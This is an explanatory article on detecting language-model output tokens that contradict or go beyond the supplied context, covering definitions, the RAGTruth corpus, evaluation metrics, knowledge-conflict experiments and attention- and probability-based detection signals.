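# Detecting tokens that conflict with the prompt from a language model's internal states

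## What makes a generated token inconsistent with the prompt?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The prompt often includes a text for the model to work from, such as an article to summarise. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches a few passages and the model uses them to answer a question. The supplied text is called the context. Most of what the model writes agrees with the context, but some contradicts it or lacks support in it. Papers call such output a contextual, faithfulness or closed-domain hallucination. One way to detect it is with a monitor, a procedure that turns the numbers the model computes as it writes into a score for each token.

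A generated token is inconsistent if it belongs to a statement that the context contradicts or does not support. In an invented example, the context reads, "The Marlow clinic moved to Harbour Street in 2024. It closes at 6 pm on weekdays." A patient asks about visiting after work, and the model answers, "It closes at 5 pm and has free parking." The context contradicts the "5", while "free parking" is unsupported because the context never mentions parking.

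*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses much the same definition. It counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span (a run of neighbouring words) that the document does not support. Paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document are exempt, so "The clinic shuts at six on Tuesdays" would not count as hallucinated.

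Their own subdivision differs slightly from the distinction between contradicted and unsupported claims. They called an error intrinsic if the model built it from material in the document and extrinsic if the material came from elsewhere. One summary in their study described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London. The article mentioned both Khan and the mayoralty but did not confirm the claim, so they classified the error as intrinsic, though it looks unsupported rather than contradicted. Later papers often treat "intrinsic" and "contradicted" as the same thing. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several such overlapping schemes and concludes that researchers are still settling on categories.

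### Faithfulness and factuality

Generated text is faithful if it agrees with the context, and factual if it agrees with the world. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes the two by the reference source used to check the output. Text can have either property without the other.

| The state of the world | The model writes | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic closes at 6 pm | "It closes at 6 pm" | yes | yes |
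| The clinic has changed its hours since and closes at 7 pm | "It closes at 6 pm" | yes | no |
| The clinic moved in 2023, and the context has the year wrong | "It moved in 2023" | no | yes |
| The clinic closes at 6 pm | "It closes at 5 pm" | no | no |

Suppose the model stored the right year in its weights during training (its parametric knowledge) and writes it in place of the year in the context without telling the reader. This correction helps someone who wants to know when the clinic moved, but misleads someone who wants to know what the document contains. A faithfulness monitor should still flag the "2023". "Free parking" can belong in the same row of the table, since the clinic may well have a free car park.

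*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) states the two tests formally. It splits an answer into claims c and compares each with a reference text R. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. An answer fails on faithfulness if R ⊭ c for any claim. It fails on factual correctness if R ⊨ ¬c for any claim, or if any specific, checkable claim (a date, a name, a number) is false. R neither supports nor contradicts "free parking", so the phrase fails on faithfulness even if the clinic does have free parking, but judging its factual correctness requires checking the clinic itself. The silent correction fails both tests, because this definition of factual correctness assumes that the reference is right. That assumption is reasonable for the general-knowledge questions with short reference answers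 that the paper studies, but it would be a poor one for a clinic's out-of-date web page.

Estimates of how much unfaithful text is nonetheless true vary. Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reported that much of the content that a reader could not infer from the source was consistent with world knowledge. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an annotated corpus used in much of the work on token-level monitors, tags inconsistent spans that might nonetheless be true. The tag appears on 1,928 of 14,289 spans (13.5%), with a rate of 29% in question answering and 8% in summaries. Maynez and colleagues also found that pretrained models had the highest share of true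 additions. That share may be higher in newer models, which store more knowledge, but none of these studies tested that.

Researchers have made different choices about whether to treat true additions as errors. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is factual. Niu and colleagues labelled such additions as hallucinations because models often get detailed facts wrong, their stored knowledge goes out of date, and RAG applications usually instruct them to add nothing. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) points out that this stricter rule suits a company whose support bot may answer only from approved documents, but concedes that in an open-ended assistant it would flag useful information as an error. The stricter rule is also practical for monitoring, because one can check an answer against the context without knowing anything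 else.

Dataset builders can also remove the overlap between the context and what the model already knows. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and colleagues, 2026) drew its questions from Wikipedia facts with references dated after 23 May 2024, later than the training data of the models it tested. The models could not have learned these facts in training, so a correct answer has to come from the context.

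### From statements to token labels

A token on its own is neither true nor false. "5" is a perfectly good thing to write about a clinic; the error is in the statement "It closes at 5 pm". To train or test a token-level monitor, somebody has to decide which words of the statement carry the blame. For a contradicted statement the natural test is which words one would have to change, and here changing "5" to "6" repairs the sentence. An unsupported statement has no such repair, since the only remedy is to delete it. If each word is one token, a reasonable labelling of the answer looks like this:

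| Token | It | closes | at | 5 | pm | and | has | free | parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent (1) or not (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Begin, inside, outside | O | O | O | B | O | O | O | B | I |

The bottom row uses the scheme from *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026), which marks where a span begins (B), where it continues (I) and everything outside it (O). Another annotator could reasonably have marked "5 pm" or "has free parking".

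A phrase can conflict with the prompt even when no token in it is wrong by itself. One passage in RAGTruth recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's output recommended an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Every number in that phrase occurs in the passage, but the model gave the wrong range for the best pictures, and the annotators marked the whole phrase. A monitor that only checks for words missing from the context would not flag it.

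Annotators mark spans of characters, which researchers then convert to token labels. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) converts them so that long words do not count more than short ones in the score. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, labels a word as inconsistent if more than half of its characters fall inside a marked span. By that rule, 5.6% of the words in RAGTruth's answers are inconsistent.

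Inconsistent words come in clumps. Itkin found a median span of five words. The probability that a word was inconsistent was 0.902 after an inconsistent word and only 0.006 after a consistent one. Since a span therefore ends after any given word with probability 0.098, these rates imply that about 5.8% of words are inconsistent, or 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.098). Some of the clumping occurs because annotators mark phrases, and some probably occurs because the model continues from text that includes its own wrong words. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, therefore separate the first token of a span from the "conditional" tokens after it, which the model writes with the error already in place. They counted tokens instead of words and found median span lengths of six to eight.

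### How RAGTruth was built

Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 answers, one from each of six models to each of 2,965 prompts. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. The prompts cover three tasks: question answering, data-to-text writing and news summarisation. In question answering, the model gets an everyday question and three retrieved passages. In data-to-text writing, it writes an overview of a restaurant or bar from a structured Yelp record with up to three customer reviews.

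The annotators came from a professional vendor, held bachelor's degrees in English, communications or a related field, and earned $25 an hour. Two of them marked each answer independently, and answers on which they differed considerably received a third review. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers and 78.8% on spans. The "5" versus "5 pm" problem would produce such a gap, so some of a monitor's apparent mistakes on single tokens are disagreements over where a phrase begins or ends.

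Each span received one of four labels: evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information, or subtle baseless information. The "conflict" labels mark contradicted text, and the "baseless information" labels mark unsupported text.

| Label | In the context | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | the record lists reservations as "false" | the restaurant takes reservations |
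| Subtle conflict | the law bars "disparaging" trademarks | the law bars "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | the record lists takeout as "true" | customers can have takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | stir in onions | stir in cooked onions |

In the clinic answer, "5" would be an evident conflict and "free parking" would be evident baseless information. The distinction between evident and subtle is not as clear as it sounds. One example of subtle baseless information is a happy hour "available daily from 4 pm to 7 pm", where the source contained only a customer's praise for the happy hour. Those times look as invented as the delivery service.

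Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. Overall, 43.1% of answers contained at least one marked span, rising to 68.6% in data-to-text writing. For question answering, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports rates ranging from 4.4% of answers for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Whether some spans count as errors depends on the annotation rules. When a field in a restaurant's record was empty, models often wrote as though the answer were "no", and the annotators marked that as baseless. This rule accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked spans in data-to-text writing.

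All six models date from 2023, which limits what the corpus can show about current ones. It remains in use because it has few alternatives. Furumai and colleagues knew of no other public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough for token-level tests. Ridder and colleagues' dataset has token labels, but they were assigned by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### What the model computes, and when

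Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token of the text so far as a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Two kinds of component update the hidden state.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to 1, and adds to the current vector a mixture of what it reads at those positions, in proportion to the weights. When the model has written "It closes at", a head might put most of its weight on the "6" in the context. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 such heads. A feed-forward layer, by contrast, transforms each position's vector separately, with no access to the others, and researchers think that these layers supply much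 of the model's parametric knowledge. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer of the stack does this:

new hidden state = old hidden state + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

After the last layer comes the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by the final hidden state h gives that token a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

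p(token) = exp(row of token · h) / sum of exp(row · h) over the whole vocabulary

The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Suppose that after "It closes at" the model gives "6" a probability of 0.55 and "5" a probability of 0.30. Random drawing will pick "5", the wrong hour, three times in ten, even though the model ranks "6" higher.

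For a monitor the order of events matters, because some quantities exist before the model picks "5" and some do not.

| Moment | What a monitor can read |
|---|---|
| Before the model picks "5" | hidden states of "at" and of everything earlier, at all layers; attention weights from "at" back to the context and to the answer so far; the probability of every possible next token |
| When it picks "5" | which of those probabilities belonged to the token actually written |
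| One step later | the hidden states of "5" itself, and the attention weights from "5" to earlier tokens |
| At the end of the answer | the same quantities for all the tokens that follow |

This affected *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which steers a model with a detector that reads only attention weights. All candidate tokens at a given step share the same attention pattern, so the detector cannot distinguish "6" from "5". The method therefore compares candidate chunks of several tokens.

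An online monitor uses only the information available by the time the token appears, while a post hoc monitor may use the whole answer, including words after the suspect token. A post hoc monitor also doesn't have to examine the internal states of the model that wrote the text (the generator). Furumai and colleagues feed finished answers to a second, open model and examine the hidden states of that reader model, so the answers can come from a generator whose internals are closed.

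Many monitors contain a probe, a small classifier trained on internal states. The simplest probe computes σ(w · h + b), where h is a hidden state, w and b are learned from labelled tokens, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Ridder and colleagues attach a somewhat larger three-layer probe to a middle layer of the model and interpret its output as the probability that the current token is inconsistent.

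### Scoring a monitor

Papers on this topic often use two measures, both of which depend only on how a monitor ranks tokens. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random inconsistent token scores above a random consistent one. The clinic answer has three inconsistent and six consistent tokens, which make 18 pairs. If a monitor ranks the tokens from most to least suspicious as "5", "has", "free", "parking", and then the other five words, it orders 16 of the pairs correctly and fails only where "has" outranks "free" and "parking". Its AUROC is therefore 16/18, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

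Average precision measures how well a ranking places inconsistent tokens near the top of the list. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tokens that the monitor has flagged. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each inconsistent token, going down the list. In this example, those values are 1/1 at "5", 2/3 at "free" and 3/4 at "parking", which gives an average precision of 0.81. A random ranking scores about the share of all tokens that are inconsistent, which is one third in this tiny example.

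In real answers the share is far smaller, and the two measures then drift apart. Imagine an alarm that catches 80% of inconsistent tokens and wrongly flags 10% of consistent ones. Its AUROC is 0.85 (the mean of 0.8 and 0.9, with ties counting half) however rare the errors are. Its precision, if s is the share of inconsistent tokens, is

precision = 0.8s / (0.8s + 0.1(1 − s))

In RAGTruth, 5.6% of tokens are inconsistent with the prompt. In 1,000 tokens at that rate, the alarm correctly flags 45 of the 56 inconsistent ones and wrongly flags 94 of the 944 consistent ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false.

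Other datasets have quite different shares. In the English part of PsiloQA, another collection with marked spans, Itkin counted 53%. In answers to financial questions by the model Qwen3-8B, *BALTO* (2026) reports an average of 2.77% per answer. Gupta and Buscaldi scored the detection of first tokens separately from that of the later tokens in a span, and in their RAGTruth subset first tokens made up only 0.48% of the text. The same imaginary alarm would fare as follows:

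| Share of tokens to find | Dataset | Caught per 1,000 tokens | False alarms per 1,000 tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | PsiloQA, English (Itkin) | 424 | 47 | 90% |
| 5.6% | RAGTruth (Itkin) | 45 | 94 | 32% |
| 2.77% | financial questions (*BALTO*) | 22 | 97 | 19% |
| 0.48% | RAGTruth subset, first tokens only (Gupta and Buscaldi) | 4 | 100 | 4% |

Better generators make monitoring harder in one respect: when inconsistencies are rarer, a larger share of alarms tends to be false. On Ridder and colleagues' dataset, 57% of Llama-2-7B's answers contained an inconsistency, compared with under 6% of the newer Qwen3-4B's. A stricter alarm threshold would raise precision but miss more errors.

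Published results show the same gap. Itkin's detector, which reads the text and the output of outside models instead of the generator's internal states, reaches an AUROC of 0.840 on RAGTruth with an average precision of 0.282. One of Gupta and Buscaldi's probes finds first tokens with an AUROC of 0.90 and an area under the precision-recall curve (nearly the same as average precision) of 0.33. These precision figures are several times better than chance (0.056 and 0.024), but both detectors would still produce many false alarms. This is why *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the precision-recall figure more informative than AUROC when inconsistent tokens are sparse.

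Which monitor is better can depend on the measure. Furumai and colleagues compared several monitors on RAGTruth's questions with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader model. LLM-Check had an AUROC of 0.61 and an average precision of 0.08, while ICR Probe had a lower AUROC, 0.54, but a higher average precision, 0.27. ICR Probe probably puts a modest number of real errors near the top of its list and orders the rest almost at random. This makes it more useful than LLM-Check to someone who looks at only the few most suspicious tokens.

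## Why does a model contradict information it has been given?

A model with "6 pm" in its context may write "5 pm" for several reasons. Its parametric knowledge may contain a different closing time. It may fail to use the right passage, which is more likely when the context is long. It may already have written something wrong, such as "The clinic shuts early", and then continue in line with it. A model may also give a definite time when the context contains no closing time, in which case the answer has to come from somewhere else. A monitor built to catch one of these failures may miss the others.

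### How often it happens

Rates of unfaithfulness vary widely between tasks, and some of the highest come from questions the documents cannot answer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) introduced RIKER, a test that uses documents from a simulated universe and includes questions about entities that do not exist in it. With 128,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V3 invented answers to 30.4% of these questions, and the small model Granite-4-Tiny invented answers to 96.3%. A much larger follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), found that every model invented some answers even under the best conditions, and that the rate rose steeply as the context grew.

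In clinical summaries, *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) found that the source did not fully support 37.8% of the chunks written by Qwen3-8B and 38.3% of those by HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) found much lower rates when models explored databases and reported what they found, but it counted only true statements that the data did not support. Most models made no such statements, and the rate was below 5% for the rest.

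The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists unfaithfulness rates of 6.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. These figures predate the leading models of late 2026. Scores on FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark (2024), do not convert directly into unfaithfulness rates, because a response also fails if it does not properly address the request.

### When the context and parametric knowledge disagree

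Researchers usually study this conflict by giving a model a false statement and asking about the same fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. One false statement was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). The questions were split into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in the model's training data.

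The study distinguishes three situations, or "regimes". In the first, the prompt contains only the false statement and the question. In the second, the model has already answered the question, and the user then presents the false statement as a new source that contradicts that answer. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to use. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false statement.

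| Model | Statement alone: obscure / famous subjects | After the model's own answer: obscure / famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge: all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 70.8% |
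| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the statement appeared alone, four of the five models followed it almost every time, however famous the subject. Told to answer only from the document, all five did so essentially without exception. An earlier answer in the conversation weakened this, mainly for famous subjects. The answer had to be a real turn in the conversation, however. When the user merely wrote "You said" followed by the model's answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false statement 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% after a real turn. (DeepSeek's low figures in the middle column partly reflect the quarter of its responses that matched neither answer.)

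These results suggest that models rarely favor parametric knowledge over a short, direct statement in the context. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that parametric knowledge had a much larger effect with longer passages. They identified the answer each model gave consistently across several phrasings of a question, then prepared one passage that agreed with that answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder from an asteroid impact, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

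The effect depended on the task. When the model only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer, the conflict made little difference. When it had to answer in its own words from the passage alone, all six models did worse if the passage contradicted their own knowledge. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six, scored about 31 points lower with the absurd passage than with the agreeing one. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one.

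The two studies can be reconciled by the difference in their tasks. Jeripity Venkata's false statements contained the answer word for word, so the task was close to copying. Summaries and longer answers require paraphrase and inference, which probably raises the risk that parametric knowledge intrudes. Repetition seems to help. When Sun and colleagues included the contradicting passage several times, models answered context-only questions about as well as, or better than, they did when the passage came with an explanation of the disagreement.

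The same conflict can distort the labels used to test monitors. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 50 answers with those of human annotators. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human, and 0.90 between humans. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache and the answer repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was harmful, although the task was to judge whether the answer agreed with the passage. Datasets that rely on a language model for their labels, such as Ridder and colleagues', may contain similar errors.

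*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) examined what else affects the outcome, using 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The basic prompt named a wrong capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. The study used 47,299 of these pairs and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. Larger models tended to give the answer they had learned in training more often (a rank correlation of 0.53 across all the facts), partly because some small models had no learned answer to recall. The GPT-2 models, for example, could not say who wrote any of the books even without a conflict. In 17 of the 31 models, the learned answer was also more common for familiar countries, but this effect vanished in the two largest Qwen3 models.

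Other details of the prompt mattered at least as much. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed how often the model gave the answer it had learned in training by 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the context from 29% to 93%. The same filler lowered that share by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in Ministral-3 models. A coherent passage elaborating on the false claim, however, raised the probability of the context's answer in all 31 models.

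That last result helps explain an old disagreement. As Jeripity Venkata recounts, Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they followed the context about 96% of the time. Longpre's team swapped a name in an existing passage, often leaving details that still fitted the original name, whereas Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

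### Heads and neurons that affect the outcome

Fouilhé and colleagues also examined at which layers a model's probabilities for the two capitals diverge. They multiplied the hidden state after each layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, and compared the resulting probabilities. A decisive gap appeared only in the second half of the layers.

Attention heads in the middle and later layers seem to be part of the reason. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads", which contribute to the answer learned in training, and "context heads", which contribute to the answer in the prompt. It ranked all heads by their importance for each answer, took the top 5% of each ranking, and proposed that the two groups play mutually exclusive roles.

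Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles of attention heads are less fixed. In one experiment, they gave Gemma-2b false information about capital cities, either in one sentence or in a coherent paragraph. They switched off one head at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the answer given in the context in the one-sentence case.

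| Head removed (layer, head) | Change in the context answer's probability, one sentence | Change in the context answer's probability, coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads pushed the output away from the context when it was a single sentence and towards it when it was a paragraph. Li and colleagues attribute this reversal to the hidden states that a head receives from earlier layers, which differ between the two prompts. Heads also interact, so switching off more of them can have a smaller effect. With the coherent paragraph in the prompt, the trained answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the three most effective heads together raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

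This is a problem for any monitor that relies on a fixed set of heads. Suppose a designer picks the heads that best reveal reliance on the context when the context is one sentence, and the monitor flags tokens when those heads are inactive. On full documents, some of these heads may have the opposite role, so the monitor could miss errors or flag faithful text. The evidence is indirect, because Li and colleagues measured the effect of removing a head, whereas most monitors read its attention weights. Still, it would be prudent to choose heads whose role stays the same across several kinds of conflict, as Li and colleagues do for their method of steering a model. The designer could then check the choice by testing the monitor on a kind of conflict not used in the selection.

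Feed-forward layers also influence whether a model contradicts its context. Each layer consists of thousands of units called neurons, and each neuron adds a vector to the hidden state. "Entropy neurons" mostly add vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. They therefore hardly change which tokens rank highest, but they do change how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary (the entropy). In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons suppress copying from the context. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and replaced each entropy neuron's activity with its average value.

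In the model Phi-1.5, this meant altering 12 neurons, less than 0.2% of those in the last layer. The model then switched to the context's answer on 2.5% of the prompts where it had given neither that answer nor the one it learned in training, compared with 0.3% when the researchers altered randomly chosen neurons. On prompts where it had given the answer from training, it switched only 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Entropy neurons seem to suppress copying, but they account for few of the cases where a model overrides its context.

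A more general intervention shows that it takes a much smaller change to push a model towards copying from the prompt than towards recalling its trained answer. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) recorded hidden states for a false answer placed in a relevant sentence and in an irrelevant one, and took the average difference as a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden states pushed three small models towards recall, and subtracting it pushed them towards copying. The push towards copying needed a multiple of 3 and worked from several positions in the prompt. The push towards recall needed a multiple of 30, worked only at the position of the false answer, and made the text markedly less fluent. Even so, it made Gemma2-2B recover the trained answer in up to 66% of cases on one question set, while the push towards copying peaked at 34%.

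### When the relevant passage does not shape the answer

A model may also fail to use the right passage even when it has no strong trained answer that competes with the passage. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, classed questions as "easy" if a model answered them correctly without documents and "hard" if it did not. When given a relevant document, Gemma3-27B still answered 27.8% of the hard questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA incorrectly and declined to answer 7.0%.

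To see why, Yeh and Li compared the hidden state of the last prompt token with and without the document. In Llama4-17B, the two states differed clearly in the earlier layers but became similar again in the later ones. Yeh and Li conclude that later layers increasingly favour parametric knowledge and weaken the document's influence. This would fit the causal experiments behind the monitor ReDeEP, in which feed-forward layers overwrite information from the context. But a document can still affect the answer when the final hidden states change little. Gemma3-27B's final hidden states also changed little, yet the relevant document raised its accuracy to 65.2% on the hard questions, which are defined as those the model got wrong without help. Some of the "relevant" documents held only part of the answer, which would explain some of the remaining errors.

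Other documents in the prompt can interfere with a model's use of the relevant one. Adding three that were on topic but unhelpful lowered accuracy on the hard TriviaQA questions from 65.2% to 57.1% for Gemma3-27B and from 62.8% to 48.4% for Llama4-17B. Retrieved passages may also contradict each other, as when a search finds both the clinic's old web page and its new one. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on such conflicts and found a consistent bias towards whichever evidence came first. A model can then contradict one passage by faithfully following another. A monitor that measures only how much the model draws on the context would not detect this.

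### When the context lacks the answer

If the clinic's page does not mention parking, a faithful model has to say so. Training strongly affects whether it does. Yeh and Li gave Gemma3-27B hard TriviaQA questions, each with an on-topic document that did not help. The base version, trained only to predict text, answered wrongly 72.4% of the time and declined to answer 12.8% of the time. The version trained to follow instructions declined 74.2% of the time and answered wrongly 25.1% of the time. When the document was random and plainly unrelated, the instruction-trained version answered wrongly only 1.9% of the time. Most of the danger therefore comes from passages that look as if they should contain the answer, which search systems tend to return.

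Such a passage can even make the model answer wrongly when it would otherwise be right. The instruction-following version answered all the easy questions correctly with no document, but it answered 29.7% of them wrongly when given the unhelpful document. It answered 8.5% correctly with that document, and those answers also count as inconsistent under the strict definition of faithfulness because the document did not support them.

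Reading documents accurately gives a model only limited protection against inventing answers. In one setting of the RIKER tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% for reading the documents correctly but invented 30.4% of answers about non-existent entities. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* found that always picking the most probable token, instead of drawing one at random, gave the best overall accuracy in most cases but could increase the rate of invented answers. An invented answer can consist of the model's most probable tokens, so low probability will not always reveal it.

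### When an early error carries forward

After the program appends a token, the model treats it like any other part of the text. If the answer begins "It closes at 5", attention heads can then read the "5" in the answer as well as the "6" in the context. A sentence explaining that the patient must leave work early would follow naturally.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested how hard such errors are to reverse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The prompts included no document, so the experiment concerns errors of fact. Akarlar ran each of 61 prompts 20 times with random sampling and found 27 that produced at least two correct and two false completions. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with either "Naypyidaw" (correct) or "Yangon". In nearly all the prompts examined, the model's predictions diverged sharply right after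 the first generated token.

Akarlar then used activation patching, copying a hidden state from one run of a prompt into another run of the same prompt and letting the model continue. The states were copied between correct and false runs one layer at a time, with 24 trials for each layer and direction. A state from a false run turned a correct run false in up to 87.5% of trials, with an average of 68.5% over all 28 layers. A state from a correct run corrected a false run in at most 33.3% of trials, with an average of 16.0%.

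The gap is large, but the main figures come from the best of 28 layers and rest on few trials. When Akarlar repeated the same single patch at layer 20 in another part of the study, it turned correct runs false in 58.3% of trials instead of 87.5%. The choice of prompts may also exaggerate the asymmetry. Without any patch, the model answered the tested prompts correctly only 10.4% of the time, so a disturbed run might well have ended in a wrong answer whatever state was copied in. The study does not rule this out, because Akarlar applied random patches only to false runs. A supplied document might also make repair easier, since attention heads could still read the correct answer at every later step.

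## What do output probabilities and attention weights reveal?

The signals that require the least extra computation for a monitor are the probabilities of possible next tokens and the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens, because the model computes both anyway. Neither measures faithfulness directly, so using either one requires a reason to expect it to track errors.

### Probability and entropy

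Suppose again that after "It closes at" the model gives "6" a probability of 0.55 and "5" a probability of 0.30, and that the remaining 0.15 goes to "7". A monitor can score the written token by its probability, which makes "5" more suspicious than "6". It can also use the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

entropy = − sum of p(token) × log p(token) over the whole vocabulary

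With natural logarithms, the entropy here is 0.97. It would be 0.11 if the model gave "6" a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the program then picks, so it can show that a step is risky but cannot distinguish "5" from "6".

Low confidence can warn of a conflict with the prompt, but it is an unreliable sign. A model should have one strong candidate for the closing time if it has found it in the context, and several if it is guessing. But it can also give high probability to an unfaithful answer, for example one it learned in training. Confidence can also be high because the error is already in the text. After "It closes at 5", the token "pm" is almost certain. Probability is therefore most likely to reveal an error at the first token of a span. Even there, a faithful model may split probability among several acceptable wordings, such as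 "closes", "shuts" and "is open until".

Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, found that token probabilities were almost useless for detecting hallucinations in Llama-2-7B's responses, with an AUROC of 0.50 for questions answered from documents and 0.54 for news summaries. But the model always wrote its most probable token in this dataset, so the responses could not contain the kind of error that probability should catch best, such as a "5" drawn at random when the model ranked "6" higher.

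Scores for whole answers look somewhat better. *INTRYGUE* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) tested a probability score called MaxProb on answers by three models in RAGTruth. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.75 for question answering, but only 0.51 to 0.61 for news summaries.

### Combining uncertainty with attention

These weak results may arise because standard uncertainty scores ignore the relation between the document and the response, an explanation attributed to Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi's *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025). Bazarova and colleagues add a more specific explanation involving "induction heads", which are attention heads that copy tokens from the context. If the context contains "closes at 6" and the model has just written "closes at", an induction head attends to the "6" and raises its probability. Researchers find these heads by giving the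 model a random sequence twice and measuring how strongly each head, during the second copy, attends to the token that came next in the first copy.

When Bazarova and colleagues switched off the ten strongest induction heads, entropy rose much more than when they switched off ten random heads. Copying therefore makes a model more confident. But induction heads also seem to activate the entropy neurons described in the previous section, which can flatten the output probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, switching off induction heads reduced the activity of these neurons. If so, correct copying can also raise entropy, which would cause a detector that relies on entropy to wrongly flag the copied token.

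The evidence for that last step is weak. If entropy neurons raise entropy, removing them should lower it. According to the paper's text, entropy increased, but the figure caption implies that it fell. Removing the induction heads raised entropy, so copying still makes the model more confident on balance, though the entropy neurons could weaken this signal.

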